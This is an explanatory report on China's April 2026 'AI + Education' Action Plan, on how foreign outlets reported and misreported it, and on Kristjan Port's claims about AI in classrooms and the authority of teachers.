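# How commentators abroad received China's April 2026 plan for AI in schools

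## What the April 2026 plan says and how it was reported abroad

The "AI + Education" Action Plan is a Chinese government programme to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into education at every level by 2030. Five central bodies issued it in April 2026: the Ministry of Education; the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the Ministry of Science and Technology; and the National Data Administration. It covers lessons on AI as well as AI tutors, automatic grading, exam supervision, teacher training and campus monitoring. Commentators abroad, including Kristjan Port on Estonian public broadcasting, have variously interpreted China's school programme as a bid for technological advantage, an example to follow, a risk to young children and an extension of state surveillance.

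The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, translated the full text of China's Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) into English. Its translation is dated 13 July, so for three months foreign readers without Chinese probably had little more than news summaries to go by. CSET's editors list three dates for the original: 2 April on the document itself, 8 April as the day the ministry's website generated the file, and 10 April, when the ministry posted the plan and held its press conference. This explains why *China Unveils National 'AI+Education' Plan to Transform Classrooms by 2030* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, reports that the five bodies issued the plan on 8 April. Anyone who published commentary before 10 April was responding to China's wider programme rather than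 this text.

### Sixteen measures and three uses of AI

The plan's title covers three activities, and much of the argument abroad depends on which one a writer means. Teaching about AI means lessons on how AI works, what it can do and where it fails. Teaching with AI means using AI tools to teach or study any subject, such as tutoring a pupil in algebra or grading an essay. Administration by AI means using it to run schools, including keeping pupil records, supervising exams, monitoring safety and planning school places. Most of the plan's sixteen numbered measures fit these categories, although the ministries do not sort them this way.

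| No. | Contents | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI courses in primary and secondary schools | Teaching about AI |
| 2 | AI as a foundation course at universities; new majors | Teaching about AI |
| 3 | Vocational programmes reworked for AI-related jobs | Teaching about AI |
| 4 | AI courses for the general public | Teaching about AI |
| 5 | AI standards, training and assessment for teachers | Teaching about AI |
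| 6 | AI learning companions, models for political education, digital pupil records | Teaching with AI; the records also serve administration |
| 7 | Lesson preparation, grading, tutoring, analysis of classroom teaching | Teaching with AI; the analysis also serves administration |
| 8 | Exams, evaluation, forecasts of population and jobs, campus safety | Administration by AI |
| 9 | AI in scientific research | Outside the three |
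| 10 | Shared computing power, data and education models | Infrastructure |
| 11 | National learning platform and its applications | Infrastructure |
| 12 | "Future classrooms", digital textbooks, pupil profiles | Teaching with AI |
| 13 | Research on AI and education | Support |
| 14 | Standards, technical staff, funding | Support |
| 15 | International cooperation | Support |
| 16 | Security reviews, privacy, rules for devices in schools | Support |

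Only measure 1 deals mainly with children learning about AI in class, which is what most people would expect from a plan for AI in schools. Measures 6 to 8 would bring AI into much more of the school day. Measure 6 includes large AI models, the technology behind chatbots, built for "ideological and political education". Measure 8 covers automatic question-setting, exam supervision and grading, as well as the analysis of "massive multimodal monitoring data" for campus safety. It would also use AI to forecast population changes and help decide where resources go.

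Measure 16 lists the dangers the ministries want to prevent: forgery and fraud, academic misconduct, exam-driven competition and leaks of private information. The list does not mention pupils letting chatbots think for them, although the ministries ask schools to guide pupils towards appropriate use (measure 1) and researchers to assess AI's effects on education (measure 13).

### Goals without numbers

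By 2030, the ministries want "deep integration between AI and education" to have "basically taken shape". They want an AI education system that covers all stages of schooling, with general AI education for the rest of society. They also want to train more AI specialists, to train them better, and to have a lasting mechanism for cultivating AI literacy, roughly the knowledge and habits a person needs to use AI sensibly and judge its output. Another goal is for China's "smart education" to rank among the most influential in the world.

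The paragraph gives no figures for any of this, such as a share of schools, a number of trained teachers or hours of instruction. The April plan implements for education the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施"人工智能+"行动的意见* (2025), usually called the "AI+" opinions in English. That document does set numerical targets: adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should be more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The five bodies applied the policy to schools without including any percentages.

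The April plan also includes no measure of pupils' learning. Under measure 5, the state will write a standard for teachers' AI literacy, build assessment tools and add AI to the teacher qualification exam. For pupils, the plan promises digital tools that follow "the entire process of student learning", but it includes no test of what they know about AI and no result that would count as success or failure. China's Ministry of Education had gone a little further in a November 2024 notice, *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024), where it committed to exploring adding AI literacy to the national system that monitors the quality of compulsory education. The April plan does not repeat this commitment.

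### What the ministries order and what they leave to others

CSET's translation uses "shall be" in almost every clause, which makes it read more like a statute than the original does. In the Chinese text, China's Ministry of Education's *"人工智能+教育"行动计划* (2026), the verbs vary from clause to clause: *tuidong* (promote), *guli* (encourage), *zhidao* (guide), *tansuo* (explore). Chinese officials are used to reading these verbs as different degrees of pressure.

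The plan's firmest wording covers what the central government will do itself and what it will ask of teachers. The state will build a national computing platform for education, strengthen a national education data centre and set up security reviews for AI models used in schools. Teacher certification will include AI, and every teacher is to receive training. The only firm clause about pupils requires schools to offer AI-related courses "fully, in sufficient quantity, and with high quality", which Chinese officials also demand of ordinary school subjects.

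Most of the provisions around that clause are worded less firmly. The ministries encourage interdisciplinary teaching, promote AI in after-school programmes, and encourage but do not require localities to assess their teachers on a large scale. They also suggest exploring new ways to share a lesson between teacher and machine.

Localities make the practical decisions. Under measure 1, the ministry guides them in writing their own AI curriculum guidelines, which set the objectives, content and class hours for each stage of schooling. The closing part of the plan calls for localities and schools to draw up implementation plans suited to their circumstances. It contains no budget figure and no penalty for a district that falls behind.

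At the April press conference, Li Yi, who heads Beijing's education commission, said that every primary and secondary pupil in the city takes at least eight class hours of AI a year, as reported in China Daily's *China aims to build an AI literacy system* (2026). A class hour in a Chinese school usually lasts 40 or 45 minutes, so the minimum is six hours at most. Laurie Chen and Xiuyuan Ning of Reuters reviewed provincial plans for *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* (2026) and found that Shanghai requires at least 30 hours a year in each grade. They also found that nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities had adopted binding plans by November. Ningxia and Gansu, two poorer regions in the north-west, intend to put AI literacy into school entrance exams by 2027, according to the same report.

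So whether a child has to study AI depends heavily on where the child lives. The national plan lacks a standard for assessing students' AI skills, and local exams may end up providing one, with each region deciding what to test. Selena Guo of the research firm China Policy told Chen and Ning that widely accepted ways of assessing school-level AI competence "are still being built".

### The documents before and after

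The April plan is one of a series, and foreign reports often give the contents of one document with the date of another. The November 2024 notice set what is now the most quoted goal, to "basically universalize AI education in primary and secondary schools" by 2030. Under the notice, younger primary pupils experience AI technologies, older primary and junior secondary pupils learn to understand and apply them, and senior secondary pupils carry out their own projects. The ministry told schools to plan AI teaching across information technology, science, practical activities and labour education, without duplication, and did not ask for a separate subject.

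Two guidelines followed in May 2025. One deals with teaching about AI and sets goals for each level of schooling under four headings, which a briefing by the Australian Department of Education lists as cognition, skills, thinking and values. The other deals with generative AI, which produces text or images on request, and contains the strictest rule in the series. Primary pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own, such as by putting open questions to a chatbot, though their teachers may use it as a classroom aid, according to CSET's translation. Teachers may not let generative AI take over their core teaching duties, as People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025) reported.

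How far this binds anyone is uncertain. China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, noted that a "guide" (*zhinan*) is neither a law nor a regulation, and read the document as more likely a statement of intent. A feature of 29 June by the state news agency, Xinhua *China Focus* (2026), gives that reading some support. It describes a sixth-grader at a primary school in Shenyang who takes her harder mathematics questions to the chatbot Doubao. The reporter does not mention the rule or say whether an adult was with her. The April plan neither repeats nor lifts the ban, while measure 6 commits the state to developing AI learning companions for students.

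The April plan came eight months after the "AI+" opinions of August 2025. On 29 June 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its five-year plan for education, *教育发展"十五五"规划* (2026), dated 22 June. This general plan has 23 main tasks and covers everything from kindergarten places to doctoral training. It has one sentence on teaching about AI, in task 5, which calls for AI education at all stages of schooling and better AI literacy among students. A later paragraph mentions carrying out the "AI + education" action, and a few other clauses touch on AI in evaluation and international cooperation. The plan sets no numerical target for AI, whereas task 4 calls for at least two hours of physical activity a day for every school pupil. Xinhua's English summary of the plan, *China pledges to build strong educational system in 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026), does not use the words "artificial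 intelligence".

### How the news travelled

The first English accounts of the April plan came from Chinese state media on the day of the press conference. Xinhua's *China moves to bring AI into classrooms as it accelerates digital push* (2026) covered AI courses, after-school activities, university reform and tools to lighten teachers' workloads. It also mentioned the analysis of classroom interactions, which it presented as a help to teachers, but left out the models for political education, the digital pupil records, the automated exam supervision and the campus monitoring. *China to include AI in teacher exams and transform education system* (2026), from CGTN, the state's international television network, led with teacher certification and mentioned "education governance" only by name, in a closing sentence. Five days later, the only measures China Daily described in detail were among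 the plan's first five, all of them about teaching about AI.

A foreign reader who relied on these three accounts would have thought the plan was a curriculum reform. The opening of Caixin's report gave a different impression because it mentioned predicting demographic shifts and reallocating educational resources. In July, CSET's editors introduced their translation with a note that ends with the phrase "classroom surveillance of teachers and students". Each description has a basis in the plan's text, and much of the later disagreement abroad may be due to which one a commentator read first.

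Two state media outlets also made Measure 2 sound more binding than it does in Chinese. The original promotes AI *becoming* a foundation course at universities, which CSET translates as "efforts shall be made". China Daily wrote that universities "are required" to make it one, and CGTN wrote that they "will be required" to. Xinhua's "calling for" was closer to the original. The slip is small, but foreign editors would have had little reason to doubt wording from China's own English-language outlets.

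Coverage of the June plan contained larger errors. Bloomberg reported the plan on 29 June, and the next day Sizov (2026) published a Ukrainian version, *Китай вимагає щоб усі школи країни навчали штучному інтелекту* ("China demands that all the country's schools teach AI"). Sizov quoted the sentence from task 5 correctly but described it as making AI a core competence for every student, a phrase the plan does not contain. Shanghai Sun's *China to bring AI into every classroom*, a repost of a story by the Russian state broadcaster RT, was closer to the text and reported a call for AI teaching "across all educational stages".

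By 3 July, some reports abroad were describing the call as an obligation. *Китай вводит обязательное обучение искусственному интеллекту на всех уровнях образования* ("China introduces compulsory artificial intelligence teaching at all levels of education"), by Darth Sahara (2026), appeared on the Russian technology site iXBT, which cited Bloomberg. The technology site Gagadget ran the story in several languages. Its Ukrainian text, *Майбутня армія інженерів* ("The future army of engineers"), by Titarenko (Тітаренко), describes AI as a basic skill for every pupil, but its links to the sister editions describe AI teaching as compulsory. The German link calls AI a *Pflichtfach* (compulsory subject) from 2026, the French link describes it as compulsory from the start of the 2026 school year, and the Spanish link says China is obliging all schools to teach it from 2026.

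InternetUA's *Китай зробив ШІ обов'язковим предметом в освіті, скасувавши 12 000 спеціальностей* (2026), published on 6 July, reported in its headline that China had made AI a compulsory subject and abolished 12,000 university majors. The article conflates the April plan, the June plan and Bloomberg's figures on a separate university reform. It also extends the scheme to kindergartens, which the April plan does not mention, and places Fudan University in the capital instead of Shanghai.

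Neither plan supports the headline. The June plan has only one sentence on AI at all stages, and it sets no compulsory subject or starting date. The year 2026 in the headline probably comes from the period the plan covers, 2026 to 2030. The April plan is closer to the headline because it directs schools to offer AI courses in full, but it works through local curricula, lets localities decide the hours, and sets only 2030 as a target year. The claim has some basis, since pupils in Beijing and Shanghai must take a minimum number of AI lessons, and a reporter who visited only those two cities could fairly call the lessons compulsory. But the headline wrongly presents city rules as a national subject with a national start date.

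A different confusion followed the Reuters investigation of 16 November. Chen and Ning wrote that almost 200 million students are enrolled in China's primary and secondary schools, and separately that Beijing wants AI literacy to be universal among schoolchildren by 2030. The same day, the Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il merged the two statements, reporting in *Китай намерен обучить основам искусственного интеллекта почти 200 миллионов школьников* (2026) that China intends to teach the basics of AI to almost 200 million pupils. Neither the April plan nor the June plan contains such a target. The figure is an enrolment count, and it varies with which students are included. A second Xinhua *China Focus* (2026) feature, of 20 July, gives a figure of more than 220 million students in basic education, probably because that category usually includes kindergartens. The total will also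 change before 2030, and the June plan has a section on adapting schools to changes in the number of children.

Others handled the figure more carefully. Stan (2026), in *China's AI education push*, for the technology site The Next Web, distinguished the enrolment from the goal. NeoTeo (2026), in *China AI Education Plan 2030*, took the goal from Xinhua's April report and warned that the expensive Beijing boarding school in the Reuters story was one example and not representative of the country.

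The Reuters wording, universal AI *literacy*, is now the version most often repeated, but it is a bigger promise than the one in the 2024 notice, which says AI *education* will be basically universal by 2030. A ministry can check whether AI education is universal by looking at timetables, and Beijing, with its eight class hours, already meets that goal on paper. Checking literacy would take an agreed test of what pupils can do, which China does not yet have.

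## Kristjan Port's argument on Estonian public broadcasting

Kristjan Port is an Estonian sport biologist who headed Tallinn University's Institute of Health Sciences and Sport from 2008 to 2015. In April 2026, the month the Chinese ministries published their plan, he discussed China's use of AI in schools in a commentary for the Estonian public broadcaster, Eesti Rahvusringhääling (ERR). He claimed that China's experiment will force other countries to decide about AI in their own classrooms, and that the traditional authority of human teachers is open to question.

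Estonians had already been discussing both subjects. President Alar Karis told Euronews (2025) in July 2025 that teachers would spend their summer break learning to use AI chatbots. In March 2026, delegations from nearly 20 education systems met in Tallinn for an international summit on the teaching profession. They agreed that teachers remain central to good education but differed widely on how and how far to bring AI into classrooms, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Education Summit concludes with teacher-centred commitments as OECD praises Estonia* (2026).

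### Why other countries would have to decide

One way to reconstruct the reasoning behind Port's first claim is as three premises and a conclusion:

1. China is bringing AI into schools on a national scale, so people abroad will be able to see the results.
2. Governments elsewhere will not be able to ignore results on that scale, whether they are good or bad.
3. Once a government knows about the results, leaving its own schools as they are is also a choice, with consequences for its pupils.

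Therefore other countries will have to decide about AI in their classrooms, even if some of them decide against it.

A government could accept this conclusion without copying China. For example, it could add lessons about AI, keep chatbots away from younger pupils and refuse to let software mark exams. These are separate decisions, and China's results might be relevant to only one of them.

The premise about visible results is the weakest. China's Ministry of Education and its partners set no numerical targets and no measure of what pupils learn, so it is unclear what would count as results. In the closing part of the plan, they tell officials to summarise and publicise "outstanding experiences and practices" promptly. They give no such instruction for pilots that fail, so foreign governments are likely to hear more about the successes.

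The figures published so far fit this pattern. At an education conference in Beijing in August, Nie Xiaolin, a co-founder of the Chinese technology company iFLYTEK, presented trial data for Sparklight, the company's AI assistant for teachers. Nie said it makes lesson preparation more than 60 per cent more efficient and saves each teacher four to seven hours a week, according to Xinhua's *China pioneers AI-driven education as world seeks new schooling models* (2026). These figures come from the company selling the product and measure teachers' time, so a foreign education minister could not use them to judge whether pupils had learned more.

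International tests might fill part of the gap. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, would detect a large change in Chinese pupils' scores. But in the past China has entered only a few of its richer provinces and cities, and a rise in scores would not show what caused it.

A precedent also counts against the second premise. In 2019 Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review wrote about Squirrel AI, a Chinese company that offered tutoring by software. It had opened 2,000 learning centres in 200 cities and registered over a million students. Slashdot's *China's New Schoolmarm Is 'Squirrel AI'* quotes a passage in which Hao called China's efforts the world's biggest experiment on AI in education and wrote that no one could predict the outcome. Nearly seven years later, despite this very large Chinese trial, the delegations in Tallinn still disagreed about how much AI to use.

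The precedent is imperfect because Squirrel AI ran its own learning centres, and foreign governments could treat it as a private business that had little to do with their schools. The April plan is harder to dismiss because it covers the state system and every stage of education. But at least until 2030, governments would be reacting to the announcement of a programme, which may be enough to put pressure on them long before anyone has results.

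The third premise is the most convincing, and it hardly depends on China. Pupils can already open a chatbot at home. If a ministry makes no rule, teachers, parents and software companies will decide how children use it, and their decisions will vary from school to school. Estonia's teachers were training on chatbots nine months before the April plan. Port is probably right that governments cannot avoid deciding, but "force" overstates China's role, because the Chinese programme makes it more awkward for governments to put off a decision they already faced.

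### Whether China is running an experiment

Others besides Port have used the word "experiment". The newsletter ChinaTalk used it in the title of *China's AI Education Experiment*, an article published in early April, before the ministry posted the plan. In August, Xinhua wrote approvingly of China's "large-scale experiments" with AI-driven education.

China's programme is an experiment in the everyday sense of something new whose outcome nobody knows. In research, an experiment tests whether something works, which requires comparing people who receive the new treatment with similar people who do not. The difference matters for Port's first claim because other countries could learn what AI had done for Chinese pupils only from the research kind.

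The ministries do plan some research. Measure 13 calls for ongoing "AI social experiments" and for scientific assessment of how technology affects education. Measure 11 provides for pilot projects of AI applications, measure 12 provides for pilot versions of digital teaching materials, and the closing part of the plan provides for further pilot programmes. The ministries do not define a social experiment, though, or say who will run the experiments, what outcomes the researchers will measure or whether they will publish the findings.

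The rest of the plan makes comparison harder. In August, Xinhua described it as a pivot from "pilot projects and isolated trials" to deployment across the whole system. Once every school has AI tutors, there will be no schools without them for comparison. If mathematics scores rise between 2026 and 2030, the reason might be the tutors, smaller classes as births fall, a new textbook or better teacher training, and a researcher would struggle to separate these causes.

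Some districts will adopt AI tools earlier than others, so researchers could compare how scores change in early and late adopters over the same years. This method works if the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, which is doubtful here. Districts that move first are likely to be richer or to have keener officials, and their pupils might have improved anyway. The gap in required hours between Beijing and Shanghai cannot be used for this comparison, because it concerns lessons about AI and does not show how many pupils use AI to learn mathematics.

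A better comparison would not be hard to arrange. If a county can equip only 50 of its 100 schools in the first year, officials can choose those 50 by lot and test the pupils in all 100 at the end of the year. Because chance alone picked the 50, a clear difference in results would probably come from the tool. Measure 13 allows randomised trials like this but does not require them.

Another problem is that the ministries have committed themselves to "deep integration between AI and education" by 2030 before the results of the assessments under measure 13 can be available. A bad result might change which tools schools use or how they use them. But it is hard to see how it could lead the ministries to conclude that AI does not belong in some lessons at all, because the plan has no provision for withdrawing it.

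A government that waits for China's results before deciding may wait until 2030 and still not know what caused them. Trials that compare pupils with and without an AI tutor are a better guide to whether the tools help, and several of these trials come from outside China.

### Knowing more than the pupil

Port's second claim is harder to test, because teachers have more than one kind of authority. A pupil may defer to a teacher for knowing more, for marking the work and deciding what comes next, or for behaving in a way the pupil admires. AI could weaken one of these kinds of authority without affecting the others.

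The change is easiest to see in knowledge. Mo Ziqing, the Shenyang sixth-grader with the chatbot, no longer has to wait for her teacher. She says in Xinhua's *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026) that she mainly does the work herself and uses AI to check and correct her mistakes. Checking sums is a small part of a teacher's job, but it is one of the ordinary ways children discover that the teacher knows more than they do.

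Measures 6 and 7 would make Mo's habit part of normal schooling by giving pupils AI learning companions and systems that answer their questions and tutor them. Textbooks, and later search engines, ended teachers' monopoly on facts long ago. But a chatbot comes much closer to what teachers do because, unlike a textbook, it can respond to the particular mistake a child has just made.

The same feature describes two teachers whose lessons show what may remain. An image generator mistook Kitty, a human character, for a cat, and Lu Yuxiao, who teaches English, used the mistake to explain the limits of machine understanding. Cao Wanying asked her pupils to generate pictures of Zhuge Liang, the strategist in the classic novel *The Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. They had to discuss his appearance, his clothes and the historical setting to get a convincing result.

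Lu's lesson depended on an error that any adult would notice. As the models improve, errors will become rarer and harder for a primary school teacher to catch, so teachers cannot rely on finding them for long. Cao's lesson would work just as well with a better image generator, because her expertise lay in setting a task that made the children think. If teachers keep their authority as experts, it will probably be more for knowing how to set such tasks than for knowing the answers.

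The ministries also want teachers to prove that they understand AI, new teachers through the qualification exam and current teachers through local tests. Localities would use the test results to plan further training, and the ministries mention no penalty for a low score. The national and provincial teaching awards will include projects in "smart education".

Certification may strengthen teachers' authority, since a class can expect a certified teacher to know how the software works. But it is also uncomfortable for experienced teachers, since someone who has taught Chinese literature well for thirty years will be assessed in a skill that some pupils may have picked up faster. iFLYTEK's Nie takes the optimistic view that teachers are turning from users of AI into developers of it, and gave the example of a 3D virtual experiment about measuring the height of a bell tower. Some teachers will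 enjoy this work, but being respected for it is different from being respected for mastering a subject.

Measure 7 raises a similar question about lesson preparation. It provides for software that generates teaching materials, improves lesson plans and simulates the lesson in advance. A teacher who prepares this way may well teach better, but pupils will have less reason to think the explanation on the screen is the teacher's own.

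### Grading and deciding

The plan affects teachers' power to judge pupils' work more directly. The ministries promote automatic grading of assignments and exams. Under measure 6, software will use each pupil's digital records to adjust learning pathways to the pupil's abilities and interests, and under measure 12 the state will use big data to build pupil profiles and match learning resources to them. In most classrooms today, teachers decide what a pupil should study next, such as whether to go back over fractions before moving on.

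Some of this has already begun. At one primary school in Shenyang, pupils upload their brushwork to a system that evaluates their calligraphy, and cameras on the running track record sprint times, according to Xinhua. The cameras only replace a stopwatch, but evaluating calligraphy requires a judgement about what is good, so the software takes over some of the teacher's discretion. ChinaTalk found pilot schools going further and using AI to grade children's artwork.

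The exam clauses probably take less away from classroom teachers than they appear to. China's most important exams, for entry to senior secondary school and university, are external, so a pupil's own teacher does not have the final word on them. But the teacher's mark is often the only one on homework and classwork, and pupils receive it every week.

Teachers may well be glad to give much of this up. CGTN (2026) and an article on the Macao Government Information Bureau's website both presented automated grading and tutoring as a way to reduce teachers' workload. Marking 45 similar worksheets is tedious, and few teachers would think their standing in the classroom depended on it. A teacher with that evening free might spend more time with a struggling pupil, but this depends on how schools use the hours they save, which the ministries do not regulate.

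Teachers give up some of their power to grade and also face more evaluation themselves. Measure 7 provides for AI to analyse "classroom teaching behavior". Principals and inspectors have always sat in on lessons, but only a few times a year, whereas software could analyse every lesson. The ministries describe the purpose as professional development, but they do not specify who may see the analysis or rule out its use in promotion or pay. If a school did use it that way, a teacher might start tailoring lessons to the software, and pupils would probably notice.

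The plan supports Port's second claim more strongly on what teachers decide than on what they know. Chatbots were going to weaken teachers' position as the source of answers whatever the ministries did, but the ministries chose to hand over grades and learning pathways to AI.

### Moral example

The plan opens with the long-standing Chinese principle that the fundamental task of education is "cultivating moral people". Under that principle a teacher must set an example of good conduct as well as instruct, and setting an example might seem to be the part of the job that software could not do.

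The ministries nevertheless give software a role in moral education. Measure 6 provides for AI models for ideological and political education, as part of an "immersive" approach available at all times. Measure 8 calls for exploring ways to evaluate pupils on moral education alongside academic, physical, aesthetic and labour education. Software may therefore help to teach children what is right and to assess how well they have learned it.

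Neither activity sets an example. An AI model can explain honesty well, but pupils cannot watch it admit a mistake in front of the class or keep a promise to its own disadvantage, as they can with a teacher. Measure 6 also seems to keep school staff involved, since the ministries describe the approach as "full-workforce".

Even so, the teacher's position could change. A teacher can adapt a discussion of a moral question to the children in the room and to something that happened in the playground that morning. If the children have already had an answer from a state-approved model, the teacher's version becomes a second opinion, and a cautious teacher may prefer to repeat the first. No one has documented this happening, and Port's claim has the least support here.

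### The reply that AI will not replace teachers

Chinese officials and teachers usually answer such worries by saying that teachers review what AI produces and that AI cannot replace them. This answer has a basis in policy. The May 2025 guidelines on generative AI forbid teachers to let it take over their core teaching duties. In the April plan, the ministries repeatedly describe AI as assisting or supporting teachers. They also expect to train all teachers, which would make little sense if the ministries meant to replace them.

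This reply convincingly answers someone who predicts schools without teachers. Port's claim, however, is about authority, which teachers can lose while keeping their jobs. The reply addresses that claim only in its promise of review, because a teacher who checks every grade and can change it still makes the final decision.

China's Ministry of Education and its partners did not write that promise into the April plan. No clause requires a teacher to check an automatic grade before the pupil sees it or gives the pupil a right to ask for a human decision. Measure 16 sets up a security review of AI models and the content they generate, but this review would not catch an unfair mark on one child's essay. The ban on handing over core duties comes from a guide of uncertain legal force. It is also debatable whether grading counts as a core duty, because the April plan promotes automating it.

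Review also conflicts with the ministries' other promise to teachers, less work. A teacher with 45 essays that need five minutes each has three hours and 45 minutes of marking. If the teacher rereads every essay as carefully as before, the software saves no time. Spending two minutes on each would save two hours and 15 minutes, but in two minutes many teachers would accept the suggested mark unless something looked obviously wrong. If the teacher checks only five essays, the other 40 pupils receive grades that no person has considered.

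The reply therefore holds for teachers' jobs and mostly holds for their moral example. It is weaker on grading, because teachers need time and rules to have the final word, and no such national rules exist yet. Local governments could still write such rules, since each is to produce its own implementation plan. A province could require a teacher to confirm every mark that counts towards a pupil's record, and could treat the time this takes as working hours.

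## The view that China is gaining an advantage or offering a model

Many commentators abroad have focused more on what China might gain from its school programme than on teachers' authority. Some see a rival training a generation of workers who are good with AI, and want their own governments to match it. Others think countries with too few teachers could borrow from the programme. The first group is mostly talking about teaching students about AI, and the second mostly about using AI to teach, so evidence for one view is often irrelevant to the other.

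### The race for skilled workers

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the April plan against a background of "fierce global competition". ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, summarised that report on 14 April in *China Unveils AI Integration Plan for Education* (2026), which attributes the competitive motive to the people behind the plan and mentions rival programmes in the United States, the European Union and Singapore. But the plan does not contain the newspaper's phrase or mention any rival country. It comes closest in its goal of making China's smart education one of the most influential in the world and in measure 3's instruction to train skilled workers for the national AI industry.

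Trivium China, a firm that follows Chinese policy, published a briefing on the plan the same day. *MoE releases new AI + Education plan* (2026) opened with a neutral description of a five-year plan to integrate AI across the education system, rather than with the idea of a race.

Bloomberg again wrote about competition when the State Council published the June plan. Its report, carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *China pushes all school levels to teach AI in Xi’s tech drive* (2026), linked AI teaching in schools to President Xi Jinping's "campaign to dominate advanced technologies" and to Beijing's wish for companies that can withstand Western export controls on hardware. This report was the source of the line about AI as a core competence for every student, which Sizov repeated in Ukrainian.

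Most of the commentators who call for a response are American, and many wrote before the April plan existed. In March 2025 Fortune (2025) suggested that Beijing's AI lessons could lead to "an explosion of innovation" like the one around Hangzhou, where Liang Wenfeng founded the AI company DeepSeek. Two months later the University of Florida (2025) published an article calling China "the primary competitor" in AI education. In July eSchool News (2025) ran a commentary that contrasted Chinese pilot programmes for four-year-olds with American districts that restrict AI, and warned that the difference "could prove existential".

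Mitzi Perdue, a war correspondent, took this argument furthest in the Washington Examiner's *Are China’s children winning the AI race?*, which also appeared before the April plan. She described a kindergarten class in mainland China where four-year-olds made illustrated storybooks by talking to an AI program. She argued that China is "engineering a long-term competitive advantage" by starting while children's brains are most adaptable. She wanted the United States to teach AI literacy from kindergarten and treat it as national policy, like defence.

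American officials have also linked AI education to competition with China. At a White House meeting on AI education on 4 September 2025, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said that the United States, "not China", would lead the world in AI and that young Americans would be ready to win the race, Government Technology reported. After the April plan came out, Penn (2026), in *Stop Banning AI in Schools*, on a personal blog, cited China to argue that American pupils should not have to finish high school before they can use AI.

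European examples are fewer and less prominent. The Italian site AI-Radar described the April plan as industrial policy in *AI as a Core Workforce Infrastructure*, on the grounds that an AI economy needs workers who have known the technology since school.

People in China give similar reasons. In a January 2026 interview carried by Michigan Public (2026), a woman named Wang said the lessons prepare children for life and secure "a future pool of skilled professionals". She summed this up with the slogan *keji xingguo*, building a strong nation through science and technology.

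Together, these writers make a stronger case than most of them make alone. AI raises a country's output when people in ordinary jobs use it well, and schools reach almost everyone who will do those jobs. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, published a similar argument about defence, that widespread understanding of AI gives a country a security advantage in a long contest. China's government can direct its schools to teach the subject. The United States relies on nonbinding guidance and has no dedicated funding or state-level teacher standards, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Chen and Ning cite in *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*. A country that starts late must also train teachers before it can teach children, so catching up could take years.

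### From school lessons to national strength

The benefits would take years to arrive. A nine-year-old who has her first AI lesson in 2026 will be 22, a common age for finishing a first degree, in 2039, and a 16-year-old will be 22 in 2032. Pupils who go straight to work at 18 will start sooner, but few of them will design AI models. Any lead in AI research that China gains before the early 2030s will therefore come mostly from people who have already left school.

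China's recent progress did not depend on such lessons either. Penn, citing the Stanford index, says Chinese models have effectively caught up with American ones. That is slightly generous, since the best Chinese models are still some months behind. Liang and the engineers who built these models went to school before AI lessons were common. Their success is better evidence for China's universities and its mathematics and science teaching than for AI classes at age nine.

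The university measures could have an effect much sooner, since a student who takes an AI foundation course in 2026 may graduate by 2030. Man reports in *The silicon blackboard*, an article for Macao Magazine, that Fudan University in Shanghai already has 41 dual-degree programmes combining AI with another subject, and that the first doctoral students to join came from journalism and communications. Foreign governments worried about the next ten years have more reason to look at courses like these than at primary schools.

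The teaching time is also far too short to justify Perdue's comparison with learning Mandarin from birth, since a child hears and speaks a first language for several hours every day. Beijing's minimum of eight class hours a year adds up to 96 over twelve years of school. At 40 to 45 minutes per class hour, that is 64 to 72 hours, or less than two working weeks. Shanghai's 30 hours a year would come to 360. That is enough to explain how a model learns from data and why it makes mistakes, and to let pupils build a few things.

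If a four-year-old can make a storybook by talking to a program, as in Perdue's example, an 18-year-old can probably learn to do it in an afternoon. AI tools are getting easier to use, so practice with today's versions will lose value. Joe Liu Cheuk Yin, who heads an AI association in Macao, told Man that technology has outpaced "the speed at which traditional curricula can be updated". He was arguing for school reform, but the same pace of change means that a nine-year-old's lessons on particular tools will be long out of date when she looks for work.

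Other skills may last longer, such as careful reading, statistics, and enough subject knowledge to notice a wrong answer. *Can an Educationally Declining America Compete?* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, observes that Americans worry far more about losing to China on AI than about falling achievement in their own schools. District test scores are lower than they were ten years ago. Literacy and numeracy also help adults retrain when their jobs change. An American school with a spare hour a week might do more for the country's AI workforce by spending it on mathematics.

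The race argument also exaggerates the contrast between the two countries. American pupils and teachers were widely using AI by 2026, although Perdue wrote that it was absent or banned in many classrooms. Legis1 reported that at a Senate hearing on 16 June, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester cited research by Microsoft and the Pew Research Center that found 84 per cent of American high school students use generative AI for schoolwork and 85 per cent of teachers use AI in their work. Kiley (2026), in *Opening Statement of Rep. Kevin Kiley (R-CA)*, gave a lower figure for 2024–25, when he said 60 per cent of public school teachers used an AI tool for work, almost twice as many as the year before.

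China is more cautious than its American admirers suggest. Its 2025 guidelines say primary pupils should not use open-ended content generation on their own, and the April plan sets no starting grade for AI lessons, although Penn wrote that China had "dictated" that they begin in third grade. The clearest difference between the two countries is that China's government coordinates the use of AI in schools, while American pupils and teachers mostly take it up on their own initiative.

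No one knows whether this coordination produces more capable pupils, because neither country has an agreed measure of AI literacy. US officials want to make AI literacy a condition of some federal workforce funding, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI and Workforce Readiness* asks what would count as sufficient literacy.

How much a rival would have to spend to match China is just as unclear. Chen and Ning reviewed more than 100 procurement documents and found at least $31 million committed to AI classroom equipment, training and platforms in the past year. Spread over almost 200 million pupils, that is about 16 cents each. They think the true total is likely far higher, because thousands of local budgets share the cost. The consultancy iResearch puts China's 2025 spending on all digital education at just under $83 billion, but that figure covers much more than AI.

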